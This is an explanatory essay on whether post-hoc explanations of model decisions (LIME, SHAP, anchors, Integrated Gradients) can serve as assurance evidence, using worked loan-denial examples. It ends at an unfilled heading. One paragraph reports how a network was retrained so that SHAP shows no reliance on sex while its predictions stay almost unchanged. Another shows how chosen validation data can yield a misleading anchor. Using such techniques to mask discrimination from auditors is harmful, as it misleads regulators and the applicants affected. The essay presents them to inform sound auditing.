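# Assurance standards for post-hoc explanations of AI decisions

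## What is a post-hoc explanation, and what does it take to assure one?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a trained machine-learning model gave a certain output, produced by a procedure separate from the one that computed the output. The two best-known tools for producing such explanations are LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), from 2016, and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), from 2017. Lenders, hospitals, regulators and AI developers now use the results of such tools as evidence of why a model made a particular decision. Assurance, in engineering, means justified confidence in a claim. Assuring an explanation therefore requires establishing what it is evidence of and whether that evidence is good.

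### Models, scores and decisions

A bank wants to know whether an applicant will repay a loan. It cannot observe this in advance, so it collects features that correlate with repayment, such as salary, age and existing debt. A model trained on past loans uses these features to estimate the probability of repayment, and the bank approves the loan if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, write this rule as "approve if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise deny", where x̃ is the feature values on file, p̂ is the trained model and τ is the threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, the bank denies an applicant whose estimate is 0.72.

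The tilde in x̃ indicates that the file may contain errors, and the hat in p̂ indicates that the model's estimate may differ from the true probability. Even with a perfect estimate, the lender would refuse some people who would have repaid, because it chooses the threshold according to how much risk it will accept. An explanation of the decision covers only how the model p̂ processed the file x̃.

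It also matters whether the explanation concerns the score or the decision. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* that a loan applicant probably cares less about why her credit score has its exact value than about why it falls below some cut-off, say 700. A feature can change the score a good deal without moving it across the cut-off.

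An interpretable model is simple enough that people can follow its computation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a three-rule model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again from age and number of past crimes alone. She reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use for the same purpose, which takes more than 130 factors. She calls a model a "black box" if it is secret or too complicated for anyone to understand.

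Even a readable model may need a computed explanation. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) note in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* that a path through a decision tree can include many conditions that make no difference to the outcome. For a decision list, a series of if-then rules tried in order, finding a minimal explanation is NP-hard, so a person can't in general do it by hand.

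Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes the behaviour of a whole model, and a local one describes a single output. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) gives partial dependence plots as an example of the first and SHAP as an example of the second. A partial dependence plot shows how predictions vary with one feature across the dataset. SHAP divides the difference between one person's prediction and the average prediction among that person's features. A global explanation is a poor substitute for a local one because a feature that hardly matters on average can still decide one applicant's case.

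Post-hoc explanations come in six main forms:

- A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output, as SHAP does.
- A surrogate is a simple model fitted to imitate the original, usually near one input, as in LIME.
- A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output.
- A rule names conditions under which the model gives the same output, always or nearly always.
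- A written explanation is text that a language model produces about its own output.
- An account of internals describes which parts of the model's computation produced the output.

In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) offer a useful way to think about most of these explanations, as statistics that summarize a function. A mean reduces a dataset to one number, and a local explanation reduces a complicated function to a few numbers, given a data point and often a distribution of other data. On this view, anyone can compute an explanation without knowing which question it answers, just as people often compute p-values and misinterpret them.

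### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can convince people and still misrepresent the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for separating plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) from faithfulness (how accurately it represents what the model did or would do). Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

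Checking whether explanations help people won't necessarily reveal the problem, as a thought experiment from the same paper shows. Suppose a tool highlights random content words whenever a text model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users will trust the model's output when the highlights look sensible, discount it when they look silly, and make better decisions. Yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Better decisions are therefore evidence that an explanation is useful, not that it is faithful. People also can't judge faithfulness by inspecting the explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

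Jacovi and Goldberg also hold interpretable models to the same tests, because "inherently interpretable" is itself a claim that needs testing. Researchers had regarded attention weights, the numbers that govern how a language model combines parts of its input, as a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt on this. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for judging how faithful a method is for a given model, task or range of inputs, rather than treating faithfulness as yes or no. An explanation shorter than the computation must lose information, so a determined critic can always find an input where it fails.

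### What "missed payment was a reason" can mean

Faithfulness is still too vague until someone specifies what the explanation is supposed to be right about. For example, suppose lending Rule A denies credit only if an applicant has both high debt and a missed payment, while Rule B denies credit if the applicant has either. Both rules deny an applicant who has both, and under either rule the lender might write that the missed payment was a reason. That sentence can mean at least five different things.

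| Claim about the missed payment | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| The model read it | True | True |
| Removing it would have changed the decision | True | False |
| It was enough by itself | False | True |
| It ranked first among the reasons | False: it ties with debt | False: it ties with debt |
| It causes default in the world | The rule cannot settle this | The rule cannot settle this |

The weakest claim is that the model read the feature, meaning that the output depends on the missed payment for at least some applicants. This claim can be false even when the explanation reproduces the model's outputs very well. Rudin describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the datasets she has examined, so a surrogate could predict the model's outputs from race, leading to the explanation "because they are black", although the model never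 received race as an input. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

Each rule makes a different one of the next two claims true. Under Rule A, clearing the missed payment would have brought approval, but the missed payment alone would not have brought a denial. Under Rule B, the missed payment alone was enough for a denial, and clearing it would not have brought approval. An applicant who is told "missed payment" under Rule B, settles the arrears and applies again will be denied a second time, for debt.

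The claim that removing the feature would have changed the decision is counterfactual, meaning that it concerns what the model would have output had the input been different in a stated way. Siala and colleagues give an exact form for the claim that the feature was enough. A set of the applicant's feature values is sufficient if every possible applicant who shares those values gets the same decision. If no smaller part of the set is also sufficient, the set is called a sufficient reason, or abductive explanation. Under Rule A, the applicant's only sufficient reason is the combination of debt and missed payment. Under Rule B, there are two sufficient reasons, each with a single feature value.

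Watson and colleagues relax both ideas into probabilities over a stated population. A factor's sufficiency is the share of cases with the factor that get the outcome, and its necessity is the share of cases with the outcome that have the factor. This suits real models, where few things hold without exception, but the results depend on the population, and necessity no longer concerns one applicant. If all four combinations of debt and payment history are equally common, the missed payment has a necessity of two-thirds under Rule B, even though removing it would not change our applicant's outcome. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) reports that many common post-hoc methods fail to reliably identify either sufficient or necessary features.

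Feature attributions are meant to rank features by importance, but it is not obvious what importance means here. Different attribution methods give very different results for the same prediction, and Bordt and colleagues conclude that the methods cannot all be formalising the same idea of importance. They consider counterfactual explanations better in this respect, because it is clear which question those explanations answer.

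The last claim is about what causes outcomes in the world. Missed payments may lead to default, or both may follow from losing a job. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that we cannot find out which by improving the model or the explanation. Accuracy checks compare the model's predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness checks compare the explanation with the model. Neither tests for causes, so a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model could still name a feature that does not cause the outcome. Causal claims need support from outside the model and the explanation, such as independent theory or an intervention on the system being modelled.

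None of the five claims implies that the denial was justified, either. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, stress that these methods describe a model's decisions rather than justify them. The people who chose the data and trained the model are the ones to answer why a feature should carry the weight it does.

### Explanations as evidence

Engineers who must show that a railway signal or an insulin pump is safe write an assurance case. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by SCSC, a British association of safety engineers, describes its parts. An assurance case has a top claim, an argument that breaks it into smaller claims, and evidence for each of those. It also states the context in which the claims hold and the assumptions behind them. For AI, *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) makes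 the top claim that the system will achieve its intended outcomes within a defined scope, without unacceptable risk, throughout its life. A claim about one explanation is much narrower but takes the same form.

Suppose a lender claims that removing the missed payment would have changed our applicant's denial, and offers as evidence a SHAP chart in which the missed payment has a long bar. The international standard *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022) names three places where doubt can enter an assurance case, and the lender's case is open to doubt in all three. The inference may be bad, because under Rule B the missed payment can receive a large share of the credit for a denial that its removal would not reverse. The context may be wrong, if the lender made the chart with last year's model. The evidence may be untrustworthy, because the tool usually estimates the bars from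 a sample of queries and another run could give different ones.

An explanation offered as evidence needs evidence of its own, because it is the output of a second procedure with its own errors and conditions of validity. The essay *Every Explanation Is a Simplification*, from the newsletter Burden of Proof, asks organisations to write down what a method discards, under what conditions the simplification is reliable, what would break those conditions, and how they know the conditions hold now. Without these answers, an organisation has no basis for treating a chart in a compliance file as evidence.

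A better test of the two rules than the chart is to run the model again with the missed payment cleared and everything else unchanged. That one query settles the counterfactual claim, provided that the lender actually used this model and that clearing the payment would leave the applicant's other features unchanged. (It probably wouldn't if those features include a credit score.) The demand for evidence therefore stops at assumptions that someone has written down and a reader can dispute. SCSC provides a symbol for these assumptions, an oval marked "A", and warns that drawing the diagram does not make the argument true. How much support is enough depends on the stakes, and ISO/IEC/IEEE asks for confidence in proportion to the risk reduction that the system requires.

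### Four positions

Researchers disagree about whether post-hoc explanations can meet such a demand. Rudin would use interpretable models instead wherever the stakes are high. She argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model and make it unnecessary, while one that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies this view to language models, arguing that post-hoc methods can succeed but are not guaranteed to, because ordinary training does not prepare a model for them.

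Others would keep the complex model and require proofs about it. Siala and colleagues want explanations in high-risk uses to meet a formal definition, such as that of a sufficient reason, and want an algorithm to verify that they do. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) names loan approval among the uses that need this kind of correctness.

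Some researchers are more permissive and accept an imperfect explanation once tests show it is good enough for a stated use. Jacovi and Goldberg ask for methods that are "sufficiently faithful" to be useful in practice. Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations in medicine because they can help clinicians predict a system's behaviour and catch its errors, even if they do not reproduce its reasoning. We also rely on explanations from human experts, who often cannot report how they reached a judgement.

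The most cautious users of these methods treat the results only as a source of hypotheses for other methods to test. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, takes this position on language models that explain human choices, since a model given only the outcome can write a convincing reason for it. Oh and Jin take the same position on scientific discovery, and even there they want outside support before an explanation counts as a candidate hypothesis. But their argument concerns claims about the world, so someone could accept it in full for the causes of default and still think a tested explanation is good enough to show what a lender's model would have done without the missed payment.

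## How do perturbation and sampling methods work, and how large is their error?

A perturbation method explains an output by altering the input, running the model again and summarising how the output changes. There are usually far too many possible alterations to try them all, so most of these methods try a random sample. The result is an estimate with a sampling error, which shrinks as the analyst runs more queries. Two other errors remain however many queries the analyst runs. One arises when the summary is too simple to capture the model's behaviour, and the other comes from the choice of reference data, the values that replace features treated as absent.

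### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to explain any classifier that a user can query. The method first describes the input as a list of parts that a person can recognise, such as words in a text or patches of an image, each either present or absent. For our denied loan applicant the parts are the two flags on file, high debt and a missed payment. LIME then takes four steps:

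1. Make many altered copies of the input by keeping a random subset of its parts and switching off the rest.
2. Run the model on each copy and record the output.
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance D from the original, by the formula exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
4. Pick a few features with Lasso (a regression method that sets weak coefficients to zero) and fit a weighted linear model to them by least squares.

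The coefficients of this linear surrogate are the explanation. LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L is the squared gap between g and the original model f, weighted by closeness π, and Ω penalises complexity. With 5,000 altered copies, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest took under three seconds on a laptop.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy. LIME's explanations suggested that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset. An explanation like this is useful even if its coefficients are rough, because anyone can check it against the data.

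Rule A, which denies credit only to applicants with both flags, has just four possible input files, so LIME can run on all of them without sampling. If a denial is coded as 1 and an approval as 0, and all four files count equally, the best linear fit has an intercept of −1/4 and a coefficient of 1/2 for each flag. It predicts 3/4 for our applicant, where the rule outputs 1, and −1/4 for someone with a clean file, where the rule outputs 0. This error is called surrogate misfit, and more queries can't remove it because the four files are the only possible inputs.

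The coefficients also depend on how the copies are weighted. Suppose each flag switched off multiplies a copy's weight by q. The coefficient on each flag is then 1/(1 + q), which is 1/2 when all copies count equally (q = 1), 2/3 when q is 1/2, and close to 1 when the neighbourhood is very narrow. All of these are correctly computed LIME explanations of the same decision. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that there may be no faithful linear surrogate where the model is highly non-linear even near the input. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing it to the user. This takes almost no extra work, and a LIME chart is hard to assess without it.

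### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP borrows a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the team and the prediction as the earnings. A coalition S is a set of features whose values we know, and v(S) is the model's expected output when we know only those. With n features in all, the share of feature i is

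φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out i. The factorials look worse than they are. Put the features in a random order, reveal them one at a time, and note how much the expected output changes when feature i appears. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders.

The appeal of the formula is that it is the only one with four properties, which Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, set out as follows:

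- Efficiency: the shares add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.
- Symmetry: two features that contribute equally to every coalition get equal shares.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if we add two games together, each feature's shares add up too.

However, all four properties concern v, which someone has to choose. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that one model can have many different Shapley values despite the uniqueness theorem, because methods differ in how they use the model and the training data.

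Rule A is a small example of this. The table gives the expected output (here, the probability of denial) for each coalition under two kinds of reference data. One is a single applicant with neither flag. The other is a group of applicants in which half have each flag, independently of the other.

| What we know about our applicant | Reference has neither flag | Independent 50/50 reference data |
|---|---|---|
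| Nothing | 0 | 1/4 |
| High debt | 0 | 1/2 |
| Missed payment | 0 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

When the reference case has neither flag, the missed payment adds 0 if we reveal it first and 1 if we reveal it second, so its average share is 1/2. With the 50/50 data, it adds 1/4 if we reveal it first and 1/2 if we reveal it second, so its average share is 3/8. Debt gets the same shares by symmetry. Both answers are exact. They differ because the first divides the distance from 0 to 1, while the second divides the distance from the average denial rate of 1/4 to 1.

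LIME and Shapley values compare a prediction with different reference groups. Aas and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether a driver will crash. Shapley values explain how one driver's prediction differs from the average over all licence holders, while LIME explains how it differs from the average over similar drivers. So a risk factor that the driver shares with similar drivers might look large in SHAP and small in LIME.

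### How large is the sampling error?

With n features there are 2ⁿ coalitions, so 30 features give more than a billion. Aas and colleagues put the practical limit for the full calculation at about ten features. The usual workaround is to sample orders. Each draw uses a random order of the features and a random reference applicant. The method starts with the reference applicant's values and replaces them with our applicant's values one at a time, in that order. It records how much the output changes when the feature of interest is replaced, then averages this change over the draws.

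Under Rule A with the 50/50 data, the recorded change for the missed payment is always 0 or 1. If the missed payment goes in second, the change is 1 whenever the reference applicant had no missed payment, which is half the time. If it goes in first, the change is 1 only when the reference applicant had high debt and no missed payment, which is a quarter of the time. The average is 3/8, as expected. The standard deviation of one draw is √(3/8 × 5/8), or about 0.48, so the standard error is about 0.048 with 100 draws and 0.0048 with 10,000. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes a hundred times as many queries. With 100 draws, the estimate of the missed payment's share would typically fall between 0.28 and 0.47.

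An error of 0.048 is large enough to mislead someone who only looks at which bar is longer. The two flags' true shares are exactly equal, but when both are estimated from the same 100 draws, about 95 runs in 100 will put one flag ahead of the other purely by chance.

KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose method, estimates all the shares at once. It fits a linear model to the values of sampled coalitions, much as LIME does, but with weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. A coalition of s features out of n gets the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)], where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With 15 features, a coalition of one gets 1,716 times the weight of a coalition of seven, so the small and the nearly complete coalitions have the most influence on the fit. Lundberg and Lee report that this method needs fewer model evaluations than sampling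 orders does to reach similar accuracy.

The linear form introduces error even when the shares are exact. For someone known only to have high debt, the SHAP shares for Rule A give 1/4 + 3/8 = 5/8, but the true figure in the table is 1/2. They differ because a single number per flag cannot represent that the flags matter only together.

KernelSHAP also averages over a sample of reference rows, usually from the training data, which adds sampling error. If an analyst picks 100 rows once and reuses them, repeated runs may agree closely because they share the same sampling error, and rerunning the tool won't reveal it unless the analyst draws new rows. In the 50/50 example, the average denial rate in a sample of 100 rows has a standard error of about 0.043 around its true value of 1/4.

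### When can SHAP be exact?

*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) describes exact Shapley values as NP-hard to compute. This can be shown using efficiency, the property that the shares add up to the prediction minus the average output. Suppose a model outputs 1 when a logical formula is true and 0 otherwise, and every combination of inputs is equally likely in the reference data. The average output is then the fraction of combinations that make the formula true. A fast way to compute exact SHAP values for every such model would therefore also be a fast way to count the solutions of any formula. Counting solutions is at least as hard as finding out whether one exists, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

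This is a worst case over all models, and some common models are much easier. For a linear model with independent features, the share of feature i is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean, βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ). Lundberg and Lee also give a method that takes on the order of n² steps for a model that outputs the largest of its n inputs.

Decision trees are the most useful easy case because lenders often use large collections of them. Take one leaf of a tree (an endpoint that gives an output) and one reference applicant. A mixture of the two applicants' files reaches that leaf only if certain features (a of them) come from our applicant and certain others (b of them) come from the reference applicant. Each of the a features then gets (a − 1)! b! / (a + b)! of the leaf's value, and each of the b features gets minus a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)! of it. In Rule A, if the reference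 applicant has neither flag, reaching the denial leaf requires both flags from our applicant, so a is 2, b is 0 and each flag gets 1/2. By linearity, the software can add these amounts over all leaves, trees and reference applicants.

TreeSHAP, the standard tool for trees, runs in polynomial time, whereas KernelSHAP needs thousands of model evaluations for each explanation (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026, *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*). TreeSHAP is "exact" only in the sense that it has no sampling error for the chosen reference. Aas and colleagues found that it could be highly inaccurate as an estimate of shares that account for dependence between features.

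### Anchors

An anchor is a rule that nearly guarantees the model's output. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) defines a rule's precision as the probability that the model gives the same output for a random altered input that satisfies the rule. Its coverage is the probability that a random altered input satisfies the rule. For tabular data, the method keeps the features named in the rule and fills in the rest of the row from a validation dataset.

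The search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each step it must find the most precise of several candidate rules with few queries, so it uses an algorithm designed for problems like finding the best of several slot machines in as few pulls as possible. The algorithm keeps sampling the rule with the best average so far and the other rule that could still turn out to be better. The search stops once it has a rule whose precision is at least τ (0.95 in the experiments) with probability at least 1 − δ.

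Ribeiro and colleagues obtained the anchor "FICO score ≤ 649" for a bad-loan prediction by a model of Lending Club loans. Nearer the middle of the score range, the anchor for a good-loan prediction required both a score between 649 and 699 and a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000. Unlike a list of LIME coefficients, these rules include the conditions under which they apply.

For our applicant under Rule A and the 50/50 data, high debt alone and the missed payment alone each have a precision of 1/2. Together they have a precision of 1 and a coverage of 1/4, so the anchor consists of both flags. The precision is estimated from samples, so it is subject to sampling error. Even for a rule that is never wrong, a simple binomial test needs 59 agreements in a row to show with 95% confidence that the precision exceeds 0.95.

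The validation data matter more. Suppose the lender draws them from a portfolio of troubled accounts, where 96% of people have missed a payment. High debt alone then has a precision of 0.96 and qualifies as an anchor. The only sufficient reason is still the two flags together, and Rule A approves everyone who has high debt and a clean payment record. Yet the lender could tell our applicant, with a statistical guarantee, that high debt was enough for a denial.

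### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

A quicker method for neural networks uses gradients. The gradient of the output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes as the feature changes slightly, and software can compute it for all features in one pass. But a feature can matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1.

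Their method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα.

Integrated gradients attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the model's outputs for the input x and the baseline x′. The method uses no random draws, so its only numerical error comes from replacing the integral with a finite sum. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) cites 20 to 300 steps as enough to approximate the integral to within 5%. The baseline serves as the reference data, and for images it is often a black picture.

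Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can give different results even when they use the same baseline. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one along the straight line from the baseline to the input, while the Shapley calculation gives each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

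### Which reference data?

Real features are rarely independent, and when they are dependent, the choice of reference data determines the kind of explanation produced. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a simple example. A model reads flag 1 and ignores flag 2. In the data, the two flags are always equal, and each is present half the time. The decision to be explained is for an applicant with both flags.

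There are two common ways to fill in an unknown flag. Independent sampling (also called marginal or interventional) draws its value from the whole population, regardless of the known flag's value. Conditional sampling (also called observational) draws it only from people with the same value for the known flag.

| What we know | Independent sampling | Conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
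| Flag 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flag 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Resulting shares (flag 1, flag 2) | (1/2, 0) | (1/4, 1/4) |

With conditional sampling, knowing flag 2 is enough to determine flag 1 and therefore the output, so flag 2 gets a quarter of a point even though the model never uses it. Neither column contains sampling error, so more queries would not change the results. The two sampling methods agree in general only when the features are independent, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

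Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional sampling, then approximated it with independent sampling, which is much easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue on causal grounds that SHAP should have been defined with independent sampling in the first place. A program's inputs cause its output, however the corresponding features are related in the outside world. To find out what an input does, we should therefore set its value directly without changing the others, which is what independent sampling simulates. On this view, estimating the conditional values more accurately makes SHAP worse.

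The main objection is that independent sampling runs the model on files that could not exist. If flag 2 always equals flag 1, no file can have only one of them, so the model has had no training on such files. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested how much harm this does, using artificial data in which they knew what made each record an outlier. They counted an explanation as wrong unless the five features responsible got the five largest shares. Independent sampling gave wrong explanations in a quarter of cases when the data had very little noise and in two-thirds when it had the most. Conditional sampling did far better.

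Frye and colleagues also show how a developer could exploit the problem. They trained a network to predict income from census data and then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one on 98.5% of the data, but its attribution to sex fell to zero with independent sampling. Conditional sampling gave similar explanations for both networks.

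A defender of independent sampling could reply that the zero is correct, since the retrained network no longer used sex as an input and got the same information from other inputs. I think both sides describe something real. An auditor looking for discrimination wants to know whether the network still uses that information, while someone asking which inputs it uses wants the zero. Conditional sampling can produce the kind of explanation Rudin objects to, which names race even though the model never received it.

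Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that the right choice depends on the purpose. They trained a logistic regression on Lending Club data, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced the top features one by one with their averages. Predicted risk fell much faster with the rankings from independent sampling. This result was almost guaranteed, because for a model of this kind, a feature's share under independent sampling is exactly the change in log odds when that feature is set to its average. Real applicants also often can't change one feature without changing others.

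Their other test favours conditional sampling. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, fitted a Lasso model and ranked the genes. Conditional sampling recovered more of the 40, because Lasso tends to select one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others, and conditional sampling spreads the credit across the group. A biologist choosing genes to test would want this, but a loan applicant would not, because the applicant is dealing with one particular model.

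Two papers propose compromises. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) keeps the causal idea but runs the model only on realistic inputs. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses knowledge of which features cause which others to separate a feature's direct effect from its effect through other features. Both methods require more knowledge of the data than independent sampling does.

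Another option, which Aas and colleagues recommend, is to report groups of dependent features together. In the example with two identical flags, the pair gets 1/2 with either kind of sampling, so the choice between them no longer matters. However, the explanation no longer shows which flag the model used.

### How unstable are the results in practice?

Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME in 2016 as "fairly robust to sampling noise", but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argued that LIME explanations contain uncertainty that users should not overlook. In *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026), Chugh, Prasad and Shah explained the same predictions repeatedly on four tabular datasets, including COMPAS and German credit data, and compared the top five features between runs. They scored each comparison by dividing the number of features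 that two lists share by the number that appear in either list. LIME averaged between 0.65 and 0.77. Two lists that share four of their five features score 0.67, so random sampling alone typically changed about one of the top five features between runs.

Explanations can also be unstable for reasons unrelated to sampling. Mikriukov and colleagues added small amounts of noise to the inputs of random forests and explained the results with TreeSHAP. They compared the feature rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Average agreement was 0.74 on data about wine, 0.82 on beans and 0.88 on rice. When they dropped the half of the cases in which the forest's trees disagreed most, agreement rose to 0.78, 0.94 and 0.97. So explanations are less stable where the model's predictions are less certain. This instability isn't necessarily a fault in the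 explanation, since a model's behaviour may really change between similar inputs.

The widest simulation appears in *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post by Cickovic and Serafino on the Bank of England's staff blog. They generated datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 features, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a neural network, then explained each model with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy falls after shuffling a feature. They did this 500 times, with and without correlation between the features.

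With independent features, the methods ranked the features almost perfectly. With correlated features, the median rank correlation with the true order typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs gave a negative correlation. The correlations between features had a median size of only about 0.20. The methods sometimes ranked one of the top three true drivers outside the top ten. Cickovic and Serafino, writing for themselves and not the Bank, conclude that these methods are unreliable under realistic conditions.

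I would draw the narrower conclusion that these results are a good reason not to read an attribution as a list of what causes default, but much weaker evidence that SHAP misdescribes a lender's model. The "true order" in this simulation comes from the weights that generated the data, not from the fitted models. When features are correlated, a random forest may well rely on a feature with a small true weight because it stands in for one with a large weight. An explanation that reported this accurately would be counted as wrong. The measured error therefore combines mistakes in the explanation with differences between the fitted model and the true weights. For the linear regression, comparing each explanation with the fitted coefficients would have separated the two easily.

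### What do the repairs achieve?

The simplest fix is to run more queries and report the standard error. Better sampling designs reduce the error without more queries. When the reference applicant has neither flag, each draw for Rule A assigns the missed payment 0 or 1, depending only on the order of the flags. Pairing each order with its reverse makes every pair average exactly 1/2, which eliminates the sampling error. When the reference applicants are chosen at random, some error remains because they vary from draw to draw.

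BayesLIME and BayesSHAP put an interval around each attribution. According to Chugh and colleagues, they replace the ordinary regression in LIME and KernelSHAP with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values for each coefficient. They also choose new perturbations where the surrogate's predictions are most uncertain. The intervals improve on a single number, but they measure only uncertainty about the best linear fit. With enough queries, the interval for a flag in Rule A would narrow around 1/2 or 2/3, depending on the weights, and the surrogate would fit no better. The interval also doesn't measure how the attribution would change with other reference data.

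Chugh and colleagues propose a method called EAGLE, which picks perturbations that are both close to the input and informative about the coefficients. Its scores for agreement between runs were 0.78 to 0.82, compared with 0.62 to 0.77 for BayesLIME. They also prove that the number of queries needed grows in proportion to the number of features and to the inverse square of the error allowed. But they assume that the model is linear near the input, apart from random noise, so the proof does not account for surrogate misfit.

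The comparison also fixes the number of queries at 500. On the COMPAS data, EAGLE took about 8.2 seconds per explanation and LIME took 0.11 seconds. In the time EAGLE took, LIME could have run about seventy times as many queries and cut its sampling error by a factor of about eight. Choosing perturbations carefully is worthwhile when each query is expensive, as it might be with a large model behind a paid interface. For a random forest on the lender's own computer, running more LIME queries looks better.

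Many lenders need only the order of the reasons, so a rank test is more useful to them than an interval for each bar. The analyst takes the difference between two features in each draw and tests whether its average is clearly above zero. For the two flags in Rule A, with the 50/50 data, this difference has a standard deviation of about 0.87 per draw. With that much variation, a true lead of 0.02 would take about 7,500 draws to reach two standard errors.

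An analyst who checks after every draw and stops as soon as the gap reaches two standard errors will eventually find a winner, even in an exact tie. A sound test either fixes the number of draws in advance or uses a stricter threshold to account for repeated checks. It must also be able to return "no clear order", which is the correct answer for our applicant.

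## If an attribution is computed correctly, what does it show?

Suppose the lender eliminates all sampling error and uses a single reference applicant with neither high debt nor a missed payment. Rule A denies only applicants with both flags, while Rule B denies applicants with either flag. For our applicant, who has both, each flag gets a Shapley value of 1/2 under either rule, so the two charts are identical and both are correct. Yet clearing the missed payment would reverse the denial under Rule A but not under Rule B.

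With two features and one reference applicant, the Shapley value of the missed payment is the average of just two differences:

| Change in output | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Add the missed payment to a clean file | 0 | 1 |
| Add it to a file that already has high debt | 1 | 0 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The top row bears on whether the missed payment was enough by itself, and the middle row on whether removing it would have changed the decision. The average combines these two questions. A lender could give the applicant more information than the chart does by reporting both rows, which would take a few queries.

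Other reference data can separate these two rules. If half of the reference applicants have each flag, independently, each flag gets 3/8 under Rule A and 1/8 under Rule B. But the attribution then can't distinguish Rule B from some other models. One such model outputs 1 for applicants with both flags or neither, and 1/2 for applicants with one. It also gives each flag 1/8, and removing the missed payment halves its score. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 different files, and an attribution reduces the model's outputs on all of them to ten numbers, so many models must share an attribution.

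### The impossibility theorems

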